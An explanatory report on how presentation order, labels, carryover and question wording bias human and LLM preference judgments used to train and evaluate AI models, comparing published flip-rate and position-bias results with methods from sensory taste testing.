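# How Order, Position and Wording Affect Preference Judgments of AI Outputs, and What Sensory Testing Recommends

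## What is a preference judgment, and how can presentation change it?

A preference judgment is a choice of which of two things is better. In work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person or another language model usually chooses between two responses to the same request. Developers use these choices to rank models and train new ones, so it matters whether a choice reflects the responses themselves.

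A preference judgment often also reflects how the items were presented. The judge may have favored a response because it came first or was labeled A. The judge may also have still had the previous pair in mind, or might have answered differently if the question had been worded another way. A presentation effect is any change in a judgment that comes from how the items are shown or asked about, when the items themselves stay the same. Food companies faced this problem with drinks and canned fruit decades before anyone compared chatbots. By the early 1950s, taste testers were already using the formula that most AI developers now use to turn choices into scores.

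### From a choice to a trained model

Developers ask for comparisons because the alternatives are harder. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that nobody can write complex human values down as a single scoring rule, and that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore relies on people's judgments of responses, and it has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

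A labeller is someone whom a developer pays or recruits to compare or score responses. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the labeller held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies, A and B. The scale had eight points, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, so it had no midpoint for a tie. Other designs allow ties, such as Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science, since few people have studied how small changes to an interface affect how users respond.

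Before training, Anthropic reduced the eight-point ratings to a binary signal, so a slight preference for A counted as much as a strong one. A presentation effect can therefore reverse the training label just by moving a hesitant labeller from "slightly B" to "slightly A". According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the usual record holds the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The display order is lost unless someone stores it separately. "Preferred" means only that the labeller judged a response better than the one alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

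Human labels are slow and expensive to gather, so many developers now get some or all of their labels from a model. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the source of the feedback as the key difference between RLHF and this variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the change in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does. Developers then have to ask how closely the two probabilities match and how the AI's bias affects later training.

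An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. In Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method that popularised RLAIF, the judge receives the user's prompt, some written principles and two responses marked (A) and (B). Early versions chose the response whose letter the model gave the higher probability as its next piece of text. Judges now more commonly write out some reasoning before choosing. Swapping the two responses can change the label the judge gives. Researchers noticed this position bias early. The acknowledgements of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) thank a colleague for raising it, and *HRLAIF* (2024) adds a step to the labelling stage to counter it.

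### The Bradley–Terry model

Some rule has to connect a pile of choices to a set of scores. The prevalent one, according to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item *i* a score *s*, and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at

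$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If response A scores 0.5 higher than response B, A should win with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3.0 and 2.5 give the same prediction as scores of 0.5 and 0. Equivalently, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the scores. Agresti (1992) uses this form, with wine-tasters comparing brands of chardonnay as an example. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, explained the model to food technologists using positive ratings instead of scores, so that an item's chance of winning is its own rating divided by the sum of the two ratings. An item rated 1.65 therefore beats one rated 1 with probability 1.65/2.65, or about 62%. This matches the first example because the natural logarithm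 of 1.65 is about 0.5, the gap between the scores of A and B.

Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. The developer starts with the result of each comparison and looks for the scores that make those results most probable. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that outcome. With a gap of 0.5 in A's favour, the penalty is 0.47 if the label is for A and 0.97 if it is for B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

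The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No labeller need read these new responses. The reward model stands in for the labellers, and any habit of theirs that has found its way into the scores now has an influence on text they never saw. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly.)

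The formula contains two scores and nothing about how the answers are displayed. It allows for noise, since an answer with a 62% chance of being preferred still loses 38% of the time, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the model can therefore accommodate an unreliable judge. But if a labeller clicks on the left-hand answer out of habit, the click can only enter the fitted model as chance or as evidence that that answer was good. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians have long had extensions of the model that include presentation order, though the standard reward-model formula leaves it out.

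### Four kinds of presentation effect

A position effect is a tendency to favour an item because of its place, such as first or second, left or right, or a slot in a list. In *The taste test and confounding variables*, from Psychological Review, an imaginary taster prefers one of two colas, then realises that it stood on the right, within reach of the favoured hand, which may have influenced the choice. The taster also drank that cola second, so an experimenter has to vary side and tasting order separately. For an LLM judge, position means only the order of the text in the prompt. *UDA* (2025) mentions some models that prefer the first option and some that prefer the last.

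The name on an item can affect which item people prefer. Psychological Review recounts a 1983 experiment by Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks in which sixty people tasted cola from two cups marked L and S. Both cups held the same cola, but the tasters overwhelmingly reported that cup S tasted better. AI responses are usually named "A" and "B", and A usually comes first. A preference for the letter A then can't be told apart from a preference for the first position unless the experimenter varies the letters independently of the order. Names that carry information can have further effects. *UDA* notes that judging performance differs between real model names and anonymous aliases, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a response as the judge's own or as another's can shift verdicts in either direction.

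Coffee tastes more bitter after cake than after dry toast. This is an example of carryover, in which an earlier item, or the judgment given on it, influences the judgment of a later one. Bradley quotes two food technologists, Harrison and Elder, who repeatedly saw a wide difference in score between two samples shrink when a third, better sample was added. They compared a numerical scoring scale to a "rubber yardstick". A labeller who has just read an excellent answer might mark down the next one in the same way. Carryover differs from a position effect because it depends on what came before, not on the position itself, so being second may help an item that follows a poor one and hurt an item that follows a very good one. The two effects are hard to distinguish within a single pair of tastings, because the second sample always follows the first.

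Framing effects come from the wording of the question, the instructions or the response options. In *Labels Affect Both Liking and Preference* (2014), participants smelled pairs of cheese samples and rated how strongly they preferred one to the other. Researchers told some participants that the samples were cheese and others that they were body odour, and the description affected both liking and the strength of preference. Despite the word "Labels" in the title, each participant heard one description for all the samples, so, unlike the letter S, it did not single out one sample. Wording can have a similar effect on language models, even when a question has a correct answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes logically equivalent versions of comparative maths problems in which the word "more", "less" or "equal" in the question steered models towards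 that word. Some changes of wording should change the judgment, because "Which is safer?" and "Which is more helpful?" are different questions. Problems arise when a developer mistakenly thinks that two wordings ask the same thing.

### Leaning, wavering and using the wrong criterion

A judge may change its answer when the order changes because it is biased towards a position or just because it is unsure. Two measures help to distinguish these causes. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge chooses a different response when the order is reversed. The net first-position preference, D, is the chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the chance of choosing the second. The table gives both measures for three invented judges, each of which sees pairs of equally good responses in both orders and decides afresh each time.

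| Judge | Flip rate | D |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the first response 70% of the time | 58% | 0.40 |
| Always picks the longer response | 0% | 0 |

The coin-tosser and the judge who leans towards first place have similar flip rates, but D separates them clearly. The leaning judge's 58% is the chance of picking the first response both times (0.7 × 0.7) plus the chance of picking the second both times (0.3 × 0.3). Researchers who study LLM judges use a similar pair of measures, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls position consistency and preference fairness.

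The judge that always picks the longer response passes both tests perfectly, but it is still a bad judge if length is not what the developer wanted. The fault is in its criterion, not in how the responses are presented. Lambert lists similar faults in preference data, including a liking for verbose answers, certain formatting and flattery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds labellers who reward confidence in a wrong answer, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses evidence that LLM judges favour text that is familiar to them over text that is factually better. Because these preferences are for features of the responses themselves, reordering the responses will not remove them.

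Collecting more comparisons averages out random inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a bias towards the first response if one model's responses always come first. In that case, a larger dataset only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. People can also disagree without either being mistaken, because reasonable people can want different things from an answer.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This seems a fair summary of how practitioners see the two sources. But it describes the data in general, so it doesn't imply that human labellers never favour a response because of its position.

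### Paired tests in sensory science

Sensory science measures how people respond to products through sight, smell, taste, touch and hearing. It grew in part out of psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. Its closest counterpart to a comparison of AI outputs is the paired preference test, in which each person tries two products and says which one they prefer. *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test*, from the American standards body ASTM, lists the usual reasons for running one: to support an advertising claim against a competitor, launch a new product, check a reformulated one, or find out whether a cheaper recipe will put off existing customers. *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, from ESN, a network of sensory research institutes, recommends 80 to 100 consumers from the target population, each given two coded samples in random order. The test has limits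 that apply equally to comparisons of chatbot outputs. It does not directly measure how large the preference is, and a person may prefer one product while finding both unacceptable. An even split can mean either that nobody has a strong preference or that two equal groups have opposite preferences.

Heymann (2019), in *A personal history of sensory science*, traces the first modern taste-discrimination tests to the Seagram's distillery in Kentucky in 1941 and the Carlsberg brewery in Copenhagen in 1943, and the US Army began measuring liking soon afterwards. Stone and Sidel (2004), in *Introduction to Sensory Evaluation*, explain that the army was interested because nutritious menus did not guarantee that soldiers would accept the food. These testers had to consider order because people taste samples one after another, so the flavour of the first lingers, and after several samples the palate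 tires. In 1952 the statistician Henry Scheffé published a method for analysing paired comparisons that took the order of presentation into account. Bradley warned in 1953 that taste fatigue could violate the assumptions of the standard statistical analysis, and recommended designs in which each judge tastes only a few samples per sitting.

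## How strongly does position sway LLM judges?

The size of the position effect depends on the judge, and at least as much on how close the two responses are, so a single position-bias figure for a judge means little without a description of the pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reversed the order of ordinary chatbot answers and found that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, changed its choice on about 4% of pairs. In *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), the same model changed its choice on 47% of pairs when the responses were nearly identical research proposals.

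### The measures

In the basic experiment, the judge sees each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If it must choose, it can pick the same response both times, whichever response is shown first both times, or whichever is shown second both times. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders. The flip rate is the share on which its pick changes, so the two add up to 100%.

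Neither number shows which position the judge favours. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed a measure for this called preference fairness. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first response to +1 for one that always picks the second, and 0 means no overall lean. The published formula looks complicated, but it becomes simple for a forced choice between two responses. Let *p* be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first response both times, and *r* the share on which it picks the second both times. Then

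$$\text{PF} = r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p} - p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

This equals the judge's overall share of picks for the output shown second minus its share for the output shown first. When the two outputs in each pair are equally good, it is therefore the net first-position preference, D, with the sign reversed.

Repetition stability measures how consistently a judge answers an identical prompt. The researcher sends the prompt several times and records how often the judge gives its most common answer. The table applies all five measures to four invented judges, each of which sees 100 pairs in both orders. The last column assumes three repeats of each prompt.

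| Judge | Same response / first twice / second twice | Flip rate | Position consistency | Share of first picks | Preference fairness | Repetition stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fixed answers, order matters in both directions | 50 / 25 / 25 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fixed answers, order mostly helps the first | 50 / 45 / 5 | 50% | 0.50 | 70% | −0.40 | 1.00 |
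| Fixed answers, order only helps the second | 80 / 0 / 20 | 20% | 0.80 | 40% | +0.20 | 1.00 |

Three of these judges flip on half of the pairs, but only one of them favours one position overall. The coin-tosser flips because its answers are random. The judge below it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and order determines half of its verdicts, but it favours the first response on some pairs and the second on just as many others. Only repetition stability distinguishes these two judges. The coin-tosser's stability is 0.75 rather than 0.50 because at least two of any three tosses must agree, so a stability of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds.

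### Results on ordinary comparisons

Early tests found worrying levels of position bias in LLM judges. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They tested position bias on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on only 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75%. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared three sizes of one model the same year. The largest preferred the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%, which suggested that larger models were more consistent judges.

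Shi and colleagues then ran a much bigger study, with 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families and over 150,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks. The judges compared each candidate answer with one from a fixed opponent, an older chatbot on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent judges on MT-Bench. Both scored 0.82, which means they flipped on nearly a fifth of pairs. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.57 on MT-Bench and 0.23 on DevBench.

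Randomness in the judges' answers cannot explain most of this effect. Shi and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1, and the strongest judges still had repetition stabilities above 0.95. They gave the same answer to the same prompt nearly every time, but a different one when the order changed. Longer prompts also made little difference.

Four of the judges also chose the best of three answers, with each answer taking each position once. GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0.70 to 0.34. Some drop is expected because three verdicts now have to agree instead of two, but the longer list clearly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo much more.

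Norman and colleagues provide the most useful recent figures for ordinary comparisons. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. Across 17 of these judges, the flip rate averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, whose items have an objectively correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 3.5% and 2.0%. These rates are much lower than those from 2023, though the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the pairs are different. The researchers also switched off or restricted the models' built-in reasoning, so their results may not hold for judges that reason at length before answering.

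A judge can be highly repeatable and still depend heavily on order, which Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox. Their clearest example is Qwen 3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It had the highest retest reliability of the group on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of 1, yet its verdict flipped when the order was swapped on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. The high reliability was partly due to the temperature setting of 0, which makes a model's output almost deterministic. They cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

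Ties may have inflated their separate measure of lean, which is the distance between one half and the share of judgments won by the response in position A. For Qwen 3 8B it is 0.192, but in a forced choice, a judge that flips on 19% of pairs can move position A's share at most 0.095 from one half. MT-Bench allows ties, which reduce the share of wins for both positions. The flip rates are safer to compare, and they are enough to establish the paradox.

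Position can also distort benchmark scores. RewardBench, the third benchmark in the study, consists of pairs of responses in which one is known to be better, and the standard loading procedure for testing LLM judges always puts the better one first. A judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score, so Norman and colleagues randomised the positions before using the benchmark.

### Why close pairs flip most

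Shi and colleagues found that judges became more consistent as the quality gap between two answers grew, but their measure guarantees part of this result. They estimated the gap from the judges' own verdicts, using the distance of each model's win rate from 50% and counting a flipped pair as half a win. If a judge flipped on every pair, every model's win rate would be exactly 50% and the measured gap would be zero, however different the answers were. A 90% win rate is only possible if the judge is consistent on at least 80% of pairs.

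Better evidence comes from pairs that researchers deliberately made close. In April 2026 @LechMazur (2026) launched a benchmark in which judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. The median model flipped on 45% of the pairs that counted as decisive, and the worst, GPT-5.4, flipped on 66%. A judge choosing at random would flip on 50%, so indecision could explain the median, but GPT-5.4's rate is high enough that order must have affected its choices.

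Ebadian and colleagues took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw added, so each pair was close but had a known better design. A typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed 2% of the text. Models saw 1,858 such pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder design. A model that was right in exactly one order chose a different design each time, so the share of such pairs is its flip rate. The table compares these rates with those from ordinary benchmarks.

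| Judge | MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) | JudgeBench (Norman and colleagues) | Near-identical proposals (from counts in Ebadian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 9% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 16% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 2% | 47% |

Every judge flips more on the near-identical proposals, but the size of the increase varies a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the steadiest of the five throughout. Opus 4.6 is almost as steady on the two ordinary benchmarks but the least steady on the proposals. Some of the increase arises because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. The models reasoned at length on the proposals, but not in Norman and colleagues' study, so extended reasoning evidently does not remove the effect. Newer models do better. Opus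 5 chose the sound design in both orders on 77.9% of pairs, against 43% for Opus 4.6.

Based on a check with human experts, about 14% of the pairs may not contain a real flaw. This affects the accuracy figures but not the count of flips, which doesn't depend on which design is better.

The Bradley–Terry model helps to explain the pattern if a position term, β, is added to the log-odds in favour of the response shown first. With β at 0.5 and two equally good responses, the first wins 62% of the time, and a judge that decides afresh each time flips on 53% of pairs. If one response scores 2 points higher on the log-odds scale, it wins 92% of the time when it comes first and 82% when it comes second, and the flip rate drops to 23%. With a gap of 4 points, the flip rate is only 4%. The position term is the same in all three cases, so the flip rate falls only because the gap between the responses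 widens.

Most LLM judges are closer to deterministic than this. A judge with no randomness flips on exactly those pairs where the gap it perceives is smaller than the size of its position term, so its flip rate mostly reflects how many such pairs the dataset contains. A judge that can solve a maths problem perceives a large gap between a right answer and a wrong one. This may be why Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, while most other judges flipped more.

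Flip rates are therefore only comparable between judges that saw the same pairs. If one response is clearly better in most of a benchmark's pairs, a low flip rate there is weak evidence of how a judge will do on close pairs. This matters for training because developers often collect preferences between two responses from the same model, and those can be very similar.

Scoring each response on its own would avoid position bias. But when Ebadian and colleagues tried this on 1,000 of their pairs, every model became 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate at telling the sound design from the flawed one. Opus 4.6 lost the least accuracy, presumably because removing the order helped it most.

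### Which position do judges favour?

The strength and direction of position bias vary by model and benchmark. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 showed almost no bias on MT-Bench (+0.02) but favoured the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed almost none on MT-Bench (+0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (+0.22). Claude 3 Haiku scored +0.75 on DevBench. When swapping the answers changed its verdict, as it often did, it nearly always chose whichever came second. In the experiments with research proposals, by contrast, models that were right in only one order were usually right when the proposal with the sound design came first.

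Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimated the position bias of three judges on the same task, comparing summaries of news articles. The log-odds in their model include twice each judge's bias parameter, so the table doubles their estimates to match the position term β used above. A negative value means the judge favours the second summary. The third column excludes ties.

| Judge | Position term β | Chance of choosing the second of two equal summaries | Pairs with second chosen twice | Pairs with first chosen twice |
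|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.22 | 55% | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.14 | 76% | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 99% | 794 | 1 |

All three judges leaned toward the second summary, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek's estimated lean was small enough to be consistent with zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always chose the second summary unless the first was far better.

The same model, Haiku 4.5, flipped on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs. The summaries may have been harder to tell apart than the chatbot answers. The prompt may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues told the judge to output only a single letter. Their experiment does not separate these explanations. A developer needs to measure a judge's position bias on the task at hand or show each pair in both orders, because a published figure from another task can't be used to correct for it.

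### Option order in scoring rubrics

Position can matter even when the judge sees only one response. Many developers give the judge a rubric, which lists the possible scores with a description of each, and ask which score fits. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question whose options have an order.

Researchers tested six open-weight models as judges of chatbot answers, stories and summaries. For a five-point rubric, they showed the options in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge influenced only by the descriptions of the scores would then choose each position 20% of the time, even if it gave mostly fours. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time on summaries and the first 12% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time, while the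 larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% throughout.

Xu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of the text's quality, the judge's preference for particular scores, and its preference for particular positions. They found a position effect in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Neither a coarser nor a finer scale removed the bias. For most of the judges, it was strongest with two or nine options and weakest with three or five.

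When a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, a criterion's score can also depend on its position in the list. This happened in 58 of 60 tests. The average difference between a criterion's best and worst position was between 0.2 and 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was 0.8.

These shifts can change which response wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate responses per prompt, first with a fixed order of score options and then with scores averaged over the ten balanced orders. The top candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias is probably not the only reason. A single order gives whole-number scores, which often tie, and averaging breaks those ties. This would explain why the top candidate changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which has hardly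 any position bias. Still, a developer who uses one fixed order lets an arbitrary choice decide many close contests.

### Where the effect comes from

LLMs process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention lets the model draw on other tokens when it processes each one. In most current models, attention is causal, meaning that a token can draw only on those before it. The model can therefore draw on the first response when it processes the second, but not the reverse. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) finds that causal attention generally favours content earlier in the text.

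The model also has to represent each token's position. A common method is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each token's numerical vectors by an angle that depends on its position. Attention between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are and tends to weaken with distance. A judge's verdict comes after both responses, so RoPE favours the second, which is nearer. The two mechanisms have opposite effects, which may partly explain why some judges lean to the first position and others to the second.

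Swapping the responses changes the effects of both of these causes at once, so researchers have to alter the model itself to separate them. In one comparison, *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* blocks attention between the documents in the prompt but leaves RoPE in place, so the remaining effect of order must come from RoPE. The paper then introduces PINE, a method that modifies both components so that the model attends to each document equally, and proves that the output no longer depends on the documents' order.

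That proof shows how order affects the verdict, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 used order in one way on chatbot answers and in another on software tasks. The cause probably lies in training. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) suggests that models that sort search results learn to favour early positions when relevant passages are unevenly placed in their training data. It also cites evidence that the earliest tokens in a text attract a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning. The paper offers this account as a hypothesis. A judge could learn a similar bias if the better response usually came first in its training examples.

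An apparent preference for the first position might also be a preference for its label, because a model may be more likely to produce the token "A". Chujie Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), concluded that this token preference was the main cause of bias in multiple-choice questions. Labeling the first response B and the second A would separate the two effects.

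The MT-Bench paper reports a similar test that renamed the two assistants in the prompt. Claude-v1 had chosen the first answer in both orders on 75% of pairs. After the renaming, it did so on 11%, and it chose the second answer in both orders on 29%. GPT-4's results hardly changed, so the names explained much of Claude-v1's apparent position bias but almost none of GPT-4's.

In the rubric experiments, Xu and colleagues rewrote the list of options as continuous prose, and the position effect grew by about a fifth, so the list format did not cause it. Changing the temperature made no clear difference, and telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one from each end of the scale, reduced the position effect by about a third.

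A preference for the letter A at the moment of answering also can't explain what Ebadian and colleagues found in the models' reasoning. When a model got a pair right in only one order, it had correctly identified the planted flaw in that order in 85.5% of cases, so most of these successes were not lucky guesses. When models got a pair right in both orders, several of them reasoned for longer and reported less confidence if the sound design came second. The researchers suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model assesses the sound one, but they say they have no clear explanation.

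## Are human labellers swayed by position too?

Human labellers may lean slightly towards the second response, but researchers have tested people much less often than LLM judges, and most of the published figures have another possible explanation. A researcher can cheaply show an LLM every pair in both orders, but people cost more and may remember their first answer when they see a pair again. Preference datasets therefore often hold each pair in one order only, which makes it hard to tell whether labellers favour a position or the better responses happened to appear there more often.

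### A five-point gap in HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset that Nvidia released for training reward models. Three to five labellers saw each prompt with two responses. They first rated each response for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better on a scale with no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar choices. Response 2 was preferred on 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 on 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 percentage points. On the remaining 22%, the choices averaged roughly zero, favouring neither response.

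Leaving those aside, Response 2 won 53.3% of about 7,100 tasks. Chance alone would almost never produce a lean that large in so many tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the responses shown second, or that labellers may have favoured the response they read last because it made a stronger impression.

Most of the gap comes from weak preferences. Labellers found Response 2 "slightly better" on 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 on 14.8%. A position effect would produce this pattern, since position matters most when two responses are close. But the same pattern would appear if the responses shown second really were slightly better on average.

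The helpfulness ratings don't settle the question either. Response 2 had the higher rating on 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 on 33.9%, a similar gap. The labellers gave these ratings during the same task, with both responses available, so order could have affected the ratings too. The gap would point to a real difference in quality if separate people had rated each response without seeing the other.

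Reversing the order would help distinguish between the two explanations. New labellers would judge a random sample of the same pairs, with the old Response 2 shown first. The table shows how often that response should win under each explanation, excluding ties.

| Why Response 2 won more often | Wins in second place | Wins in first place |
|---|---|---|
| It was better on average | 53% | 53% |
| Labellers favour second place | 53% | 47% |
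| Both, in equal measure | 53% | 50% |

These two win rates also give an estimate of the position term, β. If *g* is the average quality advantage of the old Response 2, its log-odds of winning are *g* − β in second place and *g* + β in first place, so half their sum is *g* and half their difference is β. If labeller bias explains the whole gap, β is about −0.13. An experiment would need roughly 900 tasks with a clear winner in each order for an 80% chance of telling the first two rows of the table apart. A new project can avoid the problem by randomising the order for each labeller and recording it, because stronger models will then come first as often as second.

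*SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of social intelligence in language models, reports a similar gap. Its annotators chose option B in 43.6% of votes and option A in 39.2%, even though they had detailed criteria and had to justify every preference. The paper calls this a mild position effect, but this interpretation is correct only if the stronger models appeared as A and B equally often.

### When the correct answer is always in the same place

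In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to answer questions from several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Participants chose option 1 in 38.2% of their GPQA answers, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice questions. The researchers took this as a sign of position bias, though not a dominant one, but a preference for the right answer can easily look like a preference for a position.

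However, the GPQA file lists the correct answer first, and the researchers' interface kept that order. Option 1 was therefore always correct, so the 38.2% is the participants' accuracy. A participant with no position bias would choose option 1 about 38% of the time if they knew or could find the answer to 18% of the questions and guessed evenly among the four options on the rest. The same score could also come from someone who knew none of the answers but favoured the first option.

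The comparison with other questions doesn't help, because those had from 2 to 11 options. A person guessing at random would choose option 1 half the time with two options but a tenth of the time with ten. To measure position bias, the researchers would need to shuffle the GPQA options and count how often people choose the first one when it is wrong.

In another part of the study, participants saw an AI's two most likely answers before giving their own. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked at questions that most participants got wrong even though one of the suggestions was correct. On GPQA and BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning problems, the correct suggestion was often the second one. The researchers suspect that people anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second. They may be right, but only seven questions from those two benchmarks fell into this group, and the AI set the order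 of the suggestions.

*PerSo* (2026), a benchmark in which judges choose between two persuaders, has a similar problem with its human results. The correct answer came second in most of the items that people saw, so the paper rightly warns against treating how often they chose each position as a measure of position bias. *PerSo* randomised the order for the models, and 12 of the 15 chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time.

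### Experiments that control the order

For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They divided the workers into groups of three and gave each group one question and 15 pairs of AI answers to it. Every worker judged all 15 pairs in both orders, which gave 2,250 judgments in total. The workers opened answer A, then answer B, and had to choose the more coherent one.

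Koo and colleagues counted how often each judge chose the first answer both times and how often it chose the second both times. The table lists the higher figure first for each judge. For people, the paper gives only the higher figure.

| Judge | Same position twice, more common direction | Same position twice, other direction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | not given |
| Random choice | 25% | 24% |
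| GPT-4 | 17% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 3% |
| Baize 7B | 95% | 0% |

Someone tossing a coin would score about 25%, so the 20% for people is not in itself evidence of bias. Without the figure for the other direction, the workers' flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and their net lean from zero to 20 percentage points. Workers may also differ widely in ways the average doesn't show. If one worker in five always clicked the first answer and order had no effect on the rest, the result would also be 20%.

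Koo and colleagues conclude that people are less biased than LLMs on average, and compare them directly with Vicuna, a small open model. Of the 16 models they tested, 15 had worse figures than people did. GPT-4 was the exception, so even in 2023 people were not clearly steadier than the best LLM judge. The human and model results are fairly comparable, because the human pairs were a random sample from a similar pool of answers. But the workers saw both orders in one session and could have remembered their earlier choices, while the models judged each prompt afresh. Remembering would make the workers look less sensitive to order than labellers who see each pair once.

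Wang and colleagues make a much less fair comparison when they call their 5.1-point gap small next to the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude, which they put at 25% to 75% based on the MT-Bench paper. Those percentages are the share of pairs on which a judge favoured the same position in both orders. The HelpSteer2 gap is a difference between two totals, so preferences in opposite directions cancel out. The MT-Bench figures also come from pairs of similar answers, and GPT-4's position bias could almost disappear when one model was much better than the other.

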